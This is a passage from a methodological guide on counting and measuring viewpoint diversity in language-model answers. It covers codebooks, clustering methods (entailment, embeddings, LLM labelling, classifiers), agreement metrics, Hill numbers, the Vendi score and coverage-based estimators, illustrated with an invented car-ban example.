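The safest approach is to list every viewpoint in each answer and mark the one it endorses, if any. Researchers can then compute all three results from the same coding, and readers can see how much the results depend on the counting rule. If the study has to report one figure, counting only the endorsed viewpoint suits a question that asks for a recommendation, and counting every viewpoint mentioned suits a request for an overview.

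An answer can avoid picking a side without being a multi-view answer. "Yes, if the buses are good enough" takes a conditional position, and "let residents decide" recommends a procedure. "It's a difficult question" takes no position, and a refusal is a separate case. Wright and colleagues put neutral answers and refusals in one class, which makes it impossible to distinguish a model that gives a balanced reply from one that won't reply.

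A coder should categorize each answer by the position it takes, even if the prompt asked for a particular stance, because the model may not take that stance. For *Hidden Consensus* (2026), researchers instructed one model to agree with each prompt, another to disagree and a third to be diplomatic. On sensitive prompts, the models sometimes gave hedged or non-committal answers, so the researchers stopped treating the assigned stances as reliable labels.

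### Fixing the rules before counting

These decisions belong in a *codebook*, a written set of rules for assigning answers to viewpoints. It should specify the unit, how different two answers must be to count as different viewpoints, and how to code answers that express several views or take no position. It should also give examples of borderline cases. For the car question, part of it might read: "Code the policy the answer recommends. Ignore differences in exemptions. Treat a ban that starts more than a year away as phased. If the answer recommends two policies together, code both and mark the answer as combined."

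The researcher should fix these rules before counting, because small changes to them can change the result substantially. Merging the phased and full bans raises the top share in the car-ban table from 65% to 75%. If seven of the 13 phased-ban answers exempted taxis and six did not, splitting them on that point would lower the top share from 65% to 35%. Either rule is defensible, but a researcher who has already seen the percentages may be biased toward one of them.

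People also disagree when the rules are vague. Yao asked people which of two answers, written under different personas, covered a broader range of viewpoints, and the two people judging each pair agreed only 52% of the time. The instructions counted positions, reasons, concerns, consequences and recommendations together, so one person may have been comparing policies while the other compared arguments.

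In practice, writing a good codebook requires reading some answers first. A researcher can draft it from a trial batch, have two people apply it separately, settle their disagreements and finalize the rules. The final count should use either new answers or the whole set recoded under the final rules. Schaeffer and colleagues' labelling model was still adding rules at answer 690 of 750. Each new rule applied only to later answers, so the researchers needed another pass to make the labels consistent.

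Coders can still add viewpoints to the list after the rules are fixed. The trial batch will probably miss some rare ones, and forcing a new idea into an old category would hide the diversity the method is meant to measure. A coder who finds a new viewpoint can add it under the existing rules, then check whether any earlier answers belong there.

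## Sorting the answers into clusters

A person with a codebook can sort 20 answers by hand in a few minutes, but sorting thousands of answers, or the hundreds of separate opinions that Yao extracted for each question, usually requires software. Every automatic method has to determine whether two answers match and then build clusters from the matches. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that most of the error comes from comparing the answers, but that researchers have put most of their effort into the later calculations and used existing methods for the comparison.

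### Greedy grouping by mutual entailment

The method that Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 goes through the answers one at a time. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) gives a common version:

1. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
2. Compare the next answer with the first member of an existing cluster, and have a model judge whether each implies the other.
3. If both directions hold, add the answer to that cluster. If not, try the next cluster.
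4. If no cluster matches, start a new one, and continue until every answer has a place.

The method is greedy because it never revisits a decision. The main choice to make is the judge, which can be a small model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral, or a general language model with a prompt. The judge may also need to see the question. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) points out that "Paris" on its own doesn't entail "Paris is the capital of France". Similarly, "Yes, in stages" doesn't entail a full statement of the same view unless the judge also sees the question about cars.

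The number of comparisons depends on how much the answers differ. Sorting 20 answers takes 19 comparisons if they all agree and 190 if they all differ. Each comparison requires two checks, one in each direction, so 20 answers need between 38 and 380 checks. A thousand answers that all differ would need 999,000 checks.

One extra detail can break mutual entailment, so the typical error is to split answers that share a position. Suppose each of the 13 phased-ban answers in the car example has an even chance of including each of five optional details, such as an exemption for taxis. Two answers imply each other only if they include the same details, which has a probability of (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. The 13 answers would form about 11 clusters on average, although they all recommend the same policy.

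Hoche and colleagues measured this effect on 1,000 factual questions. For each question, they paired the shortest correct answer with the longest, such as "Charles Darwin" with a sentence that also gave the publication date of his book. The average entailment probability over both directions was only 0.29. Answers can also fail the test because they present the information in a different order, as two descriptions of heating ice do in an example from *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*.

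The best fix is probably to extract each answer's main idea first and compare only those. Another is to loosen the test, as *VISTA* (2026) does by prompting the judge to ignore differences in detail and consider only whether one answer's core claim covers the other's. But the judge then decides what the core claim is, so the prompt should include the codebook's definition of a viewpoint.

### When A matches B and B matches C

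Consider three invented answers to the car question:

- A: "Ban private cars from the centre at all hours."
- B: "Ban private cars from the centre during the day."
- C: "Ban private cars from the centre at rush hour."

A judge might reasonably decide that answers A and B propose the same policy, and that B and C do too, but that A and C do not. This could not happen with perfect logical entailment, because if A and B imply each other, and B and C imply each other, then A and C must as well. It can happen with real judges, which are more lenient and make mistakes, and with similarity scores.

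The number of clusters now depends on the matching rule, and sometimes on the order of the answers:

| Order | Match the first member | Match any member, and merge linked clusters | Match every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | {A, B} and {C} | {A, B, C} | {A, B} and {C} |
| A, C, B | {A, B} and {C} | {A, B, C} | {A, B} and {C} |
| B, A, C | {A, B, C} | {A, B, C} | {A, B} and {C} |
| B, C, A | {A, B, C} | {A, B, C} | {B, C} and {A} |

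Under the first-member rule, A, B and C form one cluster if B comes first and two clusters otherwise. In a random order, the same answers and judge therefore produce one cluster a third of the time and two the rest of the time. The greedy embedding method in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) has the same weakness, because it makes the first unassigned answer a seed and groups with it every remaining answer whose cosine similarity to the seed reaches a cut-off.

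*VISTA* avoids this by comparing all pairs and treating every chain of matches as one cluster. The order no longer matters, but a long chain can connect answers that have little in common. If the answers also included "Charge cars at rush hour" and "Charge cars on the worst days", the chain could link a total ban to almost no restriction. *HEDGE* (2025) also merges chains of mutual entailment, but filters out contradictions to keep opposite answers out of the same cluster.

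Requiring an answer to match every member of a cluster before joining it prevents chaining and always gives two clusters in this example, but which answer B is grouped with still depends on the order. This rule works best for counting viewpoints when the codebook defines them narrowly. Under any rule, shuffling the answers and running the method again is an easy way to check how much the order affects the result.

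### Grouping by embeddings

*Agglomerative clustering* builds clusters from the bottom up:

1. Turn each answer into an embedding.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair.
3. Treat each answer as its own cluster, then merge the two most similar clusters.
4. Repeat until no two clusters are similar enough to reach the cut-off.

The researcher chooses the embedding model, the cut-off and the *linkage*, which defines the similarity between two clusters. Suppose answers A and B have a similarity of 0.80, B and C 0.78, and A and C 0.60, and the cut-off is 0.70. A and B merge first. Single linkage uses the closest pair, so C joins them at 0.78. Complete linkage uses the most distant pair, so C stays separate at 0.60. Average linkage gives (0.78 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.69, so C also stays separate, but it would join if the cut-off were 0.68.

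Comparing embeddings takes much less compute than testing entailment on large samples. A thousand answers need only 1,000 passes through the embedding model, and the 499,500 pairwise similarities are simple arithmetic.

However, a cut-off doesn't carry over from one embedding model to another. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, examined sentence pairs that people had rated very dissimilar. Most models gave these pairs similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, but models in the E5 family gave them between 0.6 and 1. Yao's cut-off of 0.65 could therefore put unrelated opinions in the same cluster if used with an E5 model.

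Density clustering groups answers that lie in crowded regions. DBSCAN treats an answer as a core point if it has enough neighbours within a set distance. It puts core points within that distance of each other in the same cluster, along with their neighbours. HDBSCAN tries a range of distances and keeps the groups that persist, so the researcher sets a minimum cluster size instead of a distance. Both methods label isolated answers as noise.

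Density clustering can undercount viewpoints because a rare viewpoint looks like noise. In the car-ban table, "no ban" and "let residents decide" have one answer each. With a minimum cluster size of five, a common software default, only the phased ban is large enough to form a cluster. Researchers who use these methods should read every answer labeled as noise and sort it by hand.

### Why opposite positions can look alike

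Embeddings can place "ban cars" and "do not ban cars" close together, because the two sentences share a topic and most of their words. Cao compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Eight of nine embedding models rated the negation as closer to the original, and the ninth rated them equally close. One model gave the negation a similarity score of 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82.

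That example is worse than average. For pairs that people rated as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase was closer than the negation in 77% of cases, but for pairs rated as roughly similar, the negation was closer about half the time.

A reversal of meaning is especially hard to detect in long sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of two long sentences about research grants that differ by two words and have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98. In a larger test, Hoche and colleagues had a model replace the key fact in each of 1,000 correct answers, for instance changing the author of *The Origin of Species* from Charles Darwin to Alfred Wallace. The original and altered answers had an average similarity of 0.91.

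Frias (2026) offers an explanation in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. People can usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restating it in fresh words changes nearly the whole sentence. In Frias's test sentences, reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original, and faithful restatements shared about 6%. Frias also tested a deployed safety check meant to flag rewrites that change an instruction's meaning. It approved all 56 such rewrites, including one with a similarity score of 0.96 that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug".

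Embeddings do contain some information about stance. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same word overlap, the two best models scored a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time. But the best cut-off differed by a median of 0.26 between pairs with high and low overlap, so no single cut-off worked well for both. The test had only 80 pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

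Instructing an embedding model to look for a particular stance doesn't solve the problem either. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) told embedding models to find arguments for or against a claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three they tested, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Further training on arguments with opposite stances cut this to 2%, but on a separate set of arguments it raised the share on the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%.

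The safest approach for a viewpoint study is to sort the answers by stance first and use embeddings only within each stance, as Wright and colleagues did when they looked for recurring arguments. Sorting first matters most for short extracted opinions, because opposite views may differ by a single "not". Full answers with opposite conclusions usually give different reasons too, though they can still share most of their vocabulary.

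### Grouping by a language model

A general language model can apply a codebook directly. For a small set, one call is enough. The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) lists all the answers and has the model return a cluster number for each. A larger set needs more steps:

1. Give the model the question, the codebook and a sample of answers, and have it propose categories with definitions.
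2. Edit the list by hand, merging duplicates and rewriting vague definitions.
3. Have the model assign each answer in a separate call, with "none of these" as an option.
4. Read the answers under "none of these", add any missing categories, and assign all the answers again.

The settings are the model, the prompt, the order of the answers and whether the categories are fixed before assignment starts. Assigning 1,000 answers to categories takes about 1,000 calls per round. Putting all the answers in one call would take about 500,000 tokens if each answer has 500.

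Set size affects accuracy as well. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) compared models' groupings of error reports with a human annotator's. Grouping everything in one prompt worked well for strong models and small sets, but failed for larger sets and for a weaker model, Qwen-2.5-7B. A cumulative method, which builds the list of categories as it goes, was more robust. Classic clustering algorithms did poorly. Error reports are closer to extracted opinions than to full answers, so the results may not transfer completely to full answers.

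The typical error is inconsistency. The model may skip an answer, put it in two clusters, or change its standard partway through. *Calibrated?* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to group answers to medical questions, with a prompt that forbids skipping, duplicating or inventing answers. Software can check for all three errors, but it can't detect a change of standard.

Prompts can also contain conflicting rules. Testoni and Calixto's prompt instructs the model to group answers that recommend the same drug class and to separate answers that recommend different drugs. Both rules apply when two answers recommend different drugs in the same class, so the model can follow only one of them.

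A rule that works for facts may also be wrong for viewpoints. The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* tells the model to ignore hedges, so that "I guess Paris is the capital" matches a confident version of the same claim. On the car question, the same rule might lead a model to ignore the condition in "Yes, if the buses are good enough", even though the condition is part of the position.

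### Training a classifier on human judgements

A classifier learns what counts as the same viewpoint from examples:

1. Draw pairs of answers to the same question and have people label each pair as the same or different under the codebook.
2. Train a model to predict the labels.
3. Choose a cut-off using pairs from questions that were not in the training data.
4. Apply the classifier to the new answers and build clusters with one of the matching rules above.

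NoveltyBench uses a classifier of this kind. Labelling takes the most work, but a classifier that reads answers in pairs still needs up to 190 comparisons for 20 answers.

Hoche and colleagues avoided the labelling by having a language model mark answers to factual questions as correct or incorrect. They then trained an embedding model to place two correct answers close together and to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The average similarity of the contradictory pairs fell from 0.91 to 0.45, while the short and long correct answers scored 0.80. The model learned more from incorrect answers to the same question than from answers to other questions, which it could tell apart by topic alone.

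This shortcut works only when a question has a correct answer. The car question doesn't have one, so a classifier for viewpoints needs labels from people or from a model that follows the codebook. Its training pairs should still include answers that take different positions on the same question, especially opposite positions in similar words.

The typical problem is poor performance on new material. Frias trained a simple classifier on cosine similarity and word overlap, then measured its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on same-viewpoint and different-viewpoint pairs, for which guessing would score 50%). It scored 75% on one set of test pairs but only 53% on pairs from a separate writing session. The sets were small, but testing on only the first would have led to far too much confidence in the classifier.

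### How the methods compare with a human's groups

McCabe and colleagues compared several methods on POTATO, a set of 131 questions with more than one correct short answer, such as "Name a piece of classical music composed by Ludwig van Beethoven." They collected 100 answers to each question from GPT-4o-mini, and one person sorted them by meaning. They used three scores to compare each method's clusters with that person's groups:

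- *Pairwise agreement* is the share of answer pairs on which the method and the person agree, whether they put the pair together or apart.
- The *Fowlkes–Mallows index* ignores pairs that both keep apart. It is √(P × R), where P is the share of the method's together-pairs that the person also put together, and R is the share of the person's together-pairs that the method found.
- *Normalized mutual information* measures how much knowing an answer's cluster in one grouping tells about its cluster in the other. In a common version it is 2I / (H₁ + H₂), where I is the information that the groupings share and H₁ and H₂ are their entropies. It runs from 0 to 1.

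The car-ban table shows how the scores treat different mistakes. Suppose a person has sorted the 20 answers into clusters of 13, 3, 2, 1 and 1:

| The method's mistake | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows | Normalized mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges the phased and full bans | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Puts all answers in one cluster | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Puts every answer in its own cluster | 0.57 | 0 | 0.54 |

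The Fowlkes–Mallows index gives overly high scores to a method that puts all the answers in one cluster, and normalized mutual information does the same for one that puts each answer in its own cluster, so reporting both is useful. A method can also score about 0.85 while merging the two bans, which loses one of the five viewpoints.

McCabe and colleagues found the following averages for questions where the person saw more than one group:

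| Method | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows | Normalized mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual entailment, language model | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Mutual entailment, small trained model | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| DBSCAN, distance 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| DBSCAN, distance 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| DBSCAN, distance 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| DBSCAN, distance 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
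| HDBSCAN | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

Entailment and DBSCAN with a small distance did about equally well, and the choice of distance mattered more than the choice of method. Increasing DBSCAN's distance from 0.05 to 0.15, which lowers the required cosine similarity from 0.95 to 0.85, cut normalized mutual information from 0.71 to 0.27 but reduced the Fowlkes–Mallows index much less. This pattern is expected when a method puts too many answers in the same cluster.

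These results are weak evidence about long answers that take a position and give several reasons. An answer that names a Beethoven piece has almost no room for the extra details that stop one answer from entailing another. There was also only one annotator, so it is unknown how closely a second would have agreed, and therefore how close the methods came to the best possible score.

### Newer replacements for entailment

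*Embedding Semantic Entropy* uses *K-medoids*, which divides answers into K clusters, each centred on a real answer. That answer can serve as the cluster's label, which makes checking easier. The software embeds each answer together with the question, tries values of K from two to ten, and rejects any result with a cluster that is too loose. It then scores the clusters by comparing the spread within them to the distance between them, and stops adding clusters when the improvement levels off.

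The resulting uncertainty scores were the best or tied for best at telling wrong answers from right ones in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The margins were often small. For Falcon-7B on one set of trivia questions, the scores ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 79.6% of the time, compared with 79.1% for the original entailment method. Hoche and colleagues' trained embedding model improved existing methods more consistently, in 120 of 126 comparisons.

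Both studies support replacing entailment when the aim is to catch errors in short factual answers, but neither tested whether the clusters match the groups people would make. Good error detection doesn't require such a match, since a method could split one correct meaning into two clusters and still rank questions by uncertainty fairly well.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* has two further problems for counting viewpoints. It tunes its settings using answers labeled right or wrong, and opinions have no such labels. It also starts at two clusters unless the embeddings are practically identical, so it would probably split ten differently worded answers with the same viewpoint into at least two clusters.

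### Checking the clusters

No method is reliable enough to use without checking it on the study's own answers. A reasonable routine has five steps:

1. Read several answers from each cluster, including the ones farthest from its centre, and the most similar answers outside it.
2. Have two people group the same subset independently under the codebook. Compare them with each other, then compare the method with the version they agree on.
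3. Raise and lower the cut-off, and shuffle the answers if order can matter.
4. Repeat the grouping with a second kind of method.
5. Report the range of cluster counts and top shares, not only the preferred result.

Hayati and colleagues' annotators looked only inside the groups, but the two annotators in *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) also judged whether similar claims outside a cluster belonged in it. They rated how well the claims inside each cluster fitted together on a scale of 1 to 5. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.44, so they discussed the disagreements with a third annotator. They agreed on 87% of the 360 judgements about outside claims, though that figure may overstate their reliability if most of those claims clearly didn't belong.

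The researchers then adjusted a language model's prompts until its fit ratings correlated at 0.68 with the settled human ratings, and used the model to check the final clusters. This is a practical way to extend a small human check, but it requires collecting human labels first.

Tools for viewing many answers at once make the reading easier. Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, built an interface that shows the full text of tens to hundreds of answers. It highlights exact matches, unusual words, and sentences with similar content in similar positions. They tested it with 24 people and in eight case studies, and participants could make some comparisons they had previously considered too difficult.

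Reif and colleagues built GROVE, which draws each answer as a path through a graph of words and merges the paths where answers overlap. In three studies with 47, 44 and 40 participants, the graph helped people judge more accurately which of two sets of answers was more diverse, but a plain list was better for finding specific differences. The graph merges answers by their wording, so it works best for short answers with a similar structure. A list sorted by cluster is probably better than the graph for checking whether clusters match the codebook.

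Changing the cut-off can affect a result more than replacing the method. When Hoche and colleagues raised the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7, the chance of ranking a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one rose from 66% to 75%, and it was still rising at 0.7.

Automatic quality scores don't remove the need for judgement, because the purpose of the clustering can outweigh the score. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) grouped 25 models by their reasoning and calculated a *silhouette score*, which is high when items are much closer to their own cluster than to the next one. The score was higher for two clusters (0.334) than for three (0.237). The paper still used three, partly because two would have left 72 of 100 forecasting questions to a tie-break, and then tested by resampling whether the three clusters were stable. Using three clusters was a sensible choice for combining forecasts.

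A report on the car question might include a table like this invented one:

| Grouping | Clusters | Top share |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, after discussion | 5 | 65% |
| Language model with codebook | 5 | 65% |
| Same model, answers shuffled | 4 | 75% |
| Embeddings within each stance, lower cut-off | 4 | 75% |
| Embeddings within each stance, higher cut-off | 6 | 55% |
| Strict entailment on full answers | 17 | 10% |

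The researcher could report four to six viewpoints, with the largest holding 55% to 75% of the answers. The table should still include strict entailment, with a note that its results are left out of these ranges because reading its clusters against the codebook showed that it had separated answers with the same policy over minor details. Excluding a method merely because its count is unusual would defeat the purpose of the check.

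### If there is no single correct grouping

These checks can be criticised for measuring only agreement with one arbitrary grouping. Testoni and Calixto accept much of this criticism, calling the task "inherently underdetermined" because several groupings can be valid, depending on how abstract the categories are. They inspected 50 clusters by hand and argued that their purpose required only a reasonable grouping, not a uniquely correct one. In Schaeffer and colleagues' study, clustering algorithms also produced different groupings of the metaphors for time.

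The objection means that a claim such as "the model has five viewpoints on car bans" is true only under a particular codebook, and that counts from different methods aren't comparable. But some groupings are still better than others. A cluster that contains both "full ban now" and "no ban" is wrong under any codebook meant to separate policies.

Other conclusions still hold because merging clusters has predictable effects. Each merger lowers the cluster count by one and cannot lower the top share. If the finest defensible grouping only subdivides the coarsest, every grouping in between has a count and top share within the range set by those two. For the car answers, the finest grouping might split the phased-ban answers seven to six over the taxi exemption, and the coarsest might merge them all with the full-ban answers. The count is then between four and six, and the top share is between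 35% and 75%.

With those limits, whether most answers share one viewpoint depends on whether the taxi exemption matters, but 15 of the 20 favour some form of ban under either grouping, since both keep supporters and opponents apart. Similarly, if one model has more clusters than another under every defensible grouping, with the same procedure used for both, the choice of grouping doesn't explain the difference, though chance in the sample still could.

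## Turning clusters into numbers

Most diversity measures use only the size of each cluster. In the formulas below, n is the number of answers, k is the number of clusters, and pᵢ is the share of answers in cluster i.

### Count, top share and effective number

The *cluster count* is k, and the *top share* is the largest pᵢ. The car-ban clusters hold 13, 3, 2, 1 and 1 answers, so the count is 5 and the top share is 13/20, or 65%. The top share reflects some of the unevenness that the count leaves out, but it would still be 65% if the other seven answers formed a single cluster.

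*Shannon entropy* uses every share:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Shannon entropy is 0 when all the answers share one viewpoint and reaches its maximum, ln k, when all k viewpoints are equally common. For the car-ban answers it is −(0.65 ln 0.65 + 0.15 ln 0.15 + 0.10 ln 0.10 + 2 × 0.05 ln 0.05) = 1.094.

An entropy of 1.094 means little to most readers, so it helps to convert it into the *effective number of viewpoints*, the number of equally common viewpoints that would have the same entropy:

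effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here it is e^1.094, or 2.99. The model's five viewpoints are about as diverse as three equally common ones.

| Measure | 13, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster count | 5 | 5 |
| Top share | 65% | 20% |
| Shannon entropy | 1.094 | 1.609 |
| Effective number of viewpoints | 2.99 | 5 |
| Inverse Simpson, 1/Σpᵢ² | 2.17 | 5 |

Ratios of effective numbers are also easy to interpret. A second model might have the same shares spread over five entirely different viewpoints. Pooling 20 answers from each model would then double the effective number, from 2.99 to 5.97, but raise the entropy only from 1.094 to 1.788.

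The count, the effective number and the inverse Simpson number in the last row of the table are all what ecologists call Hill numbers. They differ in how much weight they give to rare species, or here to rare viewpoints. Without the two viewpoints that have one answer each, the clusters would contain 13, 3 and 2 answers, and the count would be 40% lower, the effective number 27% lower and the inverse Simpson number 18% lower. *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers* (Chao, Gotelli and colleagues, 2014) recommends reporting at least these three.

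### Measures that need no clusters

Some measures use the similarity of each pair of answers directly, so they don't require a cut-off. The simplest is the *mean pairwise distance*, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, averaged over all pairs.

The main weakness of the mean distance between answers is that it rises more slowly as diversity grows. If viewpoints are equally common and completely dissimilar, the mean distance in a large sample is 0.50 for two viewpoints, 0.75 for four, 0.88 for eight and 0.94 for sixteen. It can also miss differences in content. When *What and Whose Knowledge?* applied average cosine similarity to its answers, the effects of model size and web retrieval disappeared, although both were clear in the effective number of claims.

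Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that keeps growing. It takes three steps:

1. Put the similarities between all pairs of answers in an n × n table K, with 1 for each answer's similarity to itself.
2. Calculate the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n. These are numbers that summarize the table's structure. They are never negative and they add up to 1, so they can stand in for shares.
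3. Calculate exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The score runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common. If answers have a similarity of 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters, the nonzero eigenvalues equal the cluster shares, and the Vendi score of the car-ban answers is again 2.99.

Real embeddings don't give different ideas a similarity of 0. With 0.7 instead, about the median that Schaeffer and colleagues found, the Vendi score falls to 1.84 for the car-ban answers and from 5 to 2.42 for the even table. The Vendi score can also be higher than a cluster-based score, because it counts variation within clusters. For the designs of 73 websites, *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports a Vendi score of 12.0, using the version that matches the inverse Simpson number. Sorting the same sites into six types, with each leftover site as its own cluster, gave 6.0.

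A Vendi score therefore isn't a count of viewpoints, and scores are comparable only if they use the same embedding model. Computing time is rarely a problem. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) reports that it grows roughly in proportion to n³ for large samples of n answers, which is manageable for a thousand answers. Friedman and Dieng describe a faster method for samples with many more answers than the embeddings have dimensions.

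### Viewpoints the sample missed

These numbers describe only the sampled answers, and a small sample will often miss rare viewpoints. Ecologists have the same problem with species. In the 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet recorded 118 butterfly species exactly once, 74 exactly twice and 44 three times, and wanted to know how many new species he would find if he kept collecting. Statisticians later used counts like these to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew but never wrote down.

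*Measuring and Estimating Species Richness, Taxonomic and Phylogenetic Diversity* (Gotelli, Chao and Colwell, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary woods of 20 tree species each. In the first, every species makes up 5% of the trees. In the second, one species makes up 81% and the others 1% each. Two random samples of 20 trees from the first wood contained 15 and 13 species, while two from the second contained only 3 and 4.

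*Sample coverage* is the probability that a new answer would state a viewpoint already seen. Alan Turing developed the idea during his wartime codebreaking, and the usual estimate is named after him and I. J. Good:

Good–Turing coverage = 1 − f₁/n

Here f₁ is the number of *singletons*, the clusters with exactly one answer. The car-ban answers have two singletons, so the estimate is 1 − 2/20 = 0.90. About one in ten new answers should contain a viewpoint missing from the first 20.

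To see why the formula works, suppose a researcher collects n + 1 answers. The last one is new if no other answer shares its viewpoint, which makes it a singleton in the full set. Each answer is equally likely to have come last, so the probability that the last is new equals the expected share of singletons among all n + 1. *Forking* (2026) gives this as an exact identity. The usual formula uses n answers instead of n + 1, so it slightly underestimates coverage. After a single answer, its estimate is always zero.

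A version by the ecologists Anne Chao and Lou Jost also uses f₂, the number of clusters with exactly two answers:

Chao–Jost coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

For the car-ban answers, this is 1 − 0.10 × 38/40 = 0.905, so the two formulas give nearly the same result here. A bigger concern is that with only 20 answers, each singleton changes the Good–Turing estimate by five percentage points.

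### From coverage to a total number of viewpoints

McCabe and colleagues convert coverage into an estimate of how many viewpoints there are in total:

estimated number of viewpoints = kn / (n − f₁)

For the car-ban answers, this is 5 × 20/18 = 5.56. The formula divides the five observed viewpoints by the coverage of 0.90, as if seeing 90% of the probability meant seeing 90% of the viewpoints. That is true only if all viewpoints are equally likely. If the missing 10% of the probability is split among ten viewpoints with 1% each, the true total is 15.

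Both woods have 20 species, but putting the average counts for 20 trees into the formula gives about 21 for the even wood and about 5 for the uneven one. Models' answers usually resemble the uneven wood, so the formula will tend to underestimate the total.

Chao's 1984 estimator avoids the assumption by estimating only a minimum for the total. It adds ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂) to the observed count, which gives 5 + 1.9 = 6.9 for the car-ban answers. The true total could be much higher. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) points out that many different distributions fit the same sample, so the sample can't show how many rare types there are.

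The conversion fails when every answer is a singleton. With 20 answers in 20 clusters, f₁ equals n, so coverage is zero and the formula divides by zero. The sample then shows only that the total is probably well above 20.

McCabe and colleagues handle this case with a second estimate that doesn't use clusters. They link every pair of answers with a strength equal to the probability that they entail each other, averaged over the two directions. They then calculate the eigenvalues λᵢ of the resulting network's normalized Laplacian, a standard table of its connections, and add up max(0, 1 − λᵢ). Each tightly linked group adds about 1 to the sum, and looser groups add fractions. Their "hybrid" estimate is this sum when every answer is alone in its cluster, and the larger of the two estimates otherwise.

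Singletons can also be mistakes. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (Chiu and Chao) reports that false singletons from errors in reading DNA inflate diversity estimates. Overly strict clustering also creates false singletons, which inflate estimates of viewpoint diversity. In the invented comparison of grouping methods, strict entailment sorted the car-ban answers into 17 clusters, 14 of them singletons. Coverage would be 0.30 and the estimated total 57. Before using any of these formulas, the researcher should read every singleton and check that it is a separate viewpoint.

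### Correcting the entropy

Viewpoints missing from the sampled answers also make the entropy too low. McCabe and colleagues calculate that if there are more than four viewpoints, and the probability of the r-th most common is proportional to 1/r, the rarest should appear less than once in ten answers, a common sample size in research on semantic entropy.

An existing correction, the Chao–Shen estimator, changes each term of the entropy formula in two ways:

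corrected entropy = −Σ Cpᵢ ln(Cpᵢ) / [1 − (1 − Cpᵢ)ⁿ]

The Chao-Shen estimator multiplies each viewpoint's share by the coverage C, which leaves some probability for viewpoints the sample missed. It then divides each term in the entropy sum by the probability that a viewpoint with that adjusted share would appear in n answers. This gives rare viewpoints in the sample more weight, to account for similarly rare ones that were missed. With C = 0.90, the car-ban entropy rises from 1.094 to 1.319 and the effective number of viewpoints from 2.99 to 3.74.

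McCabe and colleagues' own estimator uses the same formula, but replaces C with k divided by their hybrid estimate of the total. They tested it on five open-weight models with up to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. The benchmark for each question was the entropy of 100 answers, weighted by the model's own probabilities, and they measured how far each estimate from 10 answers was from it. Averaged over the five models, the mean squared errors were:

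| Questions | Usual entropy | Chao–Shen | McCabe and colleagues | Reduction from usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 35% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 44% |
| POTATO (several correct answers) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 52% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 | 57% |

The usual estimate was too low on average, and the new one had the smallest error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The new estimate reduces the bias, although the survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as correcting the bias. An error of 0.77 on BioASQ is still large. The benchmark is probably a little low too, since 100 answers can also miss rare meanings.

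The correction can raise the entropy too much. On three POTATO questions, one model gave only two different answers in 100 attempts, and one was very rare. Both happened to appear in the first ten attempts, and the corrected entropy was at least ten times too high. The study also took the clusters as given. McCabe and colleagues note that if the clustering wrongly separates answers with the same meaning, the entropy may already be too high, and the correction would then increase the error.

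Among newer methods, *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) blends the two estimates of the total according to coverage instead of switching between them, and reports that most of its gains come with the smallest samples. Another, *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms*, fits a distribution to the cluster sizes as a whole. In its simulations, the usual entropy estimate did well when the sample was large compared with the number of categories, and poorly when there were far more categories than the sample could include. For a question with a handful of viewpoints, collecting 50 answers instead of 10 is likely to help more than choosing the best estimator.

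### How much of its range a model shows in 1,000 answers

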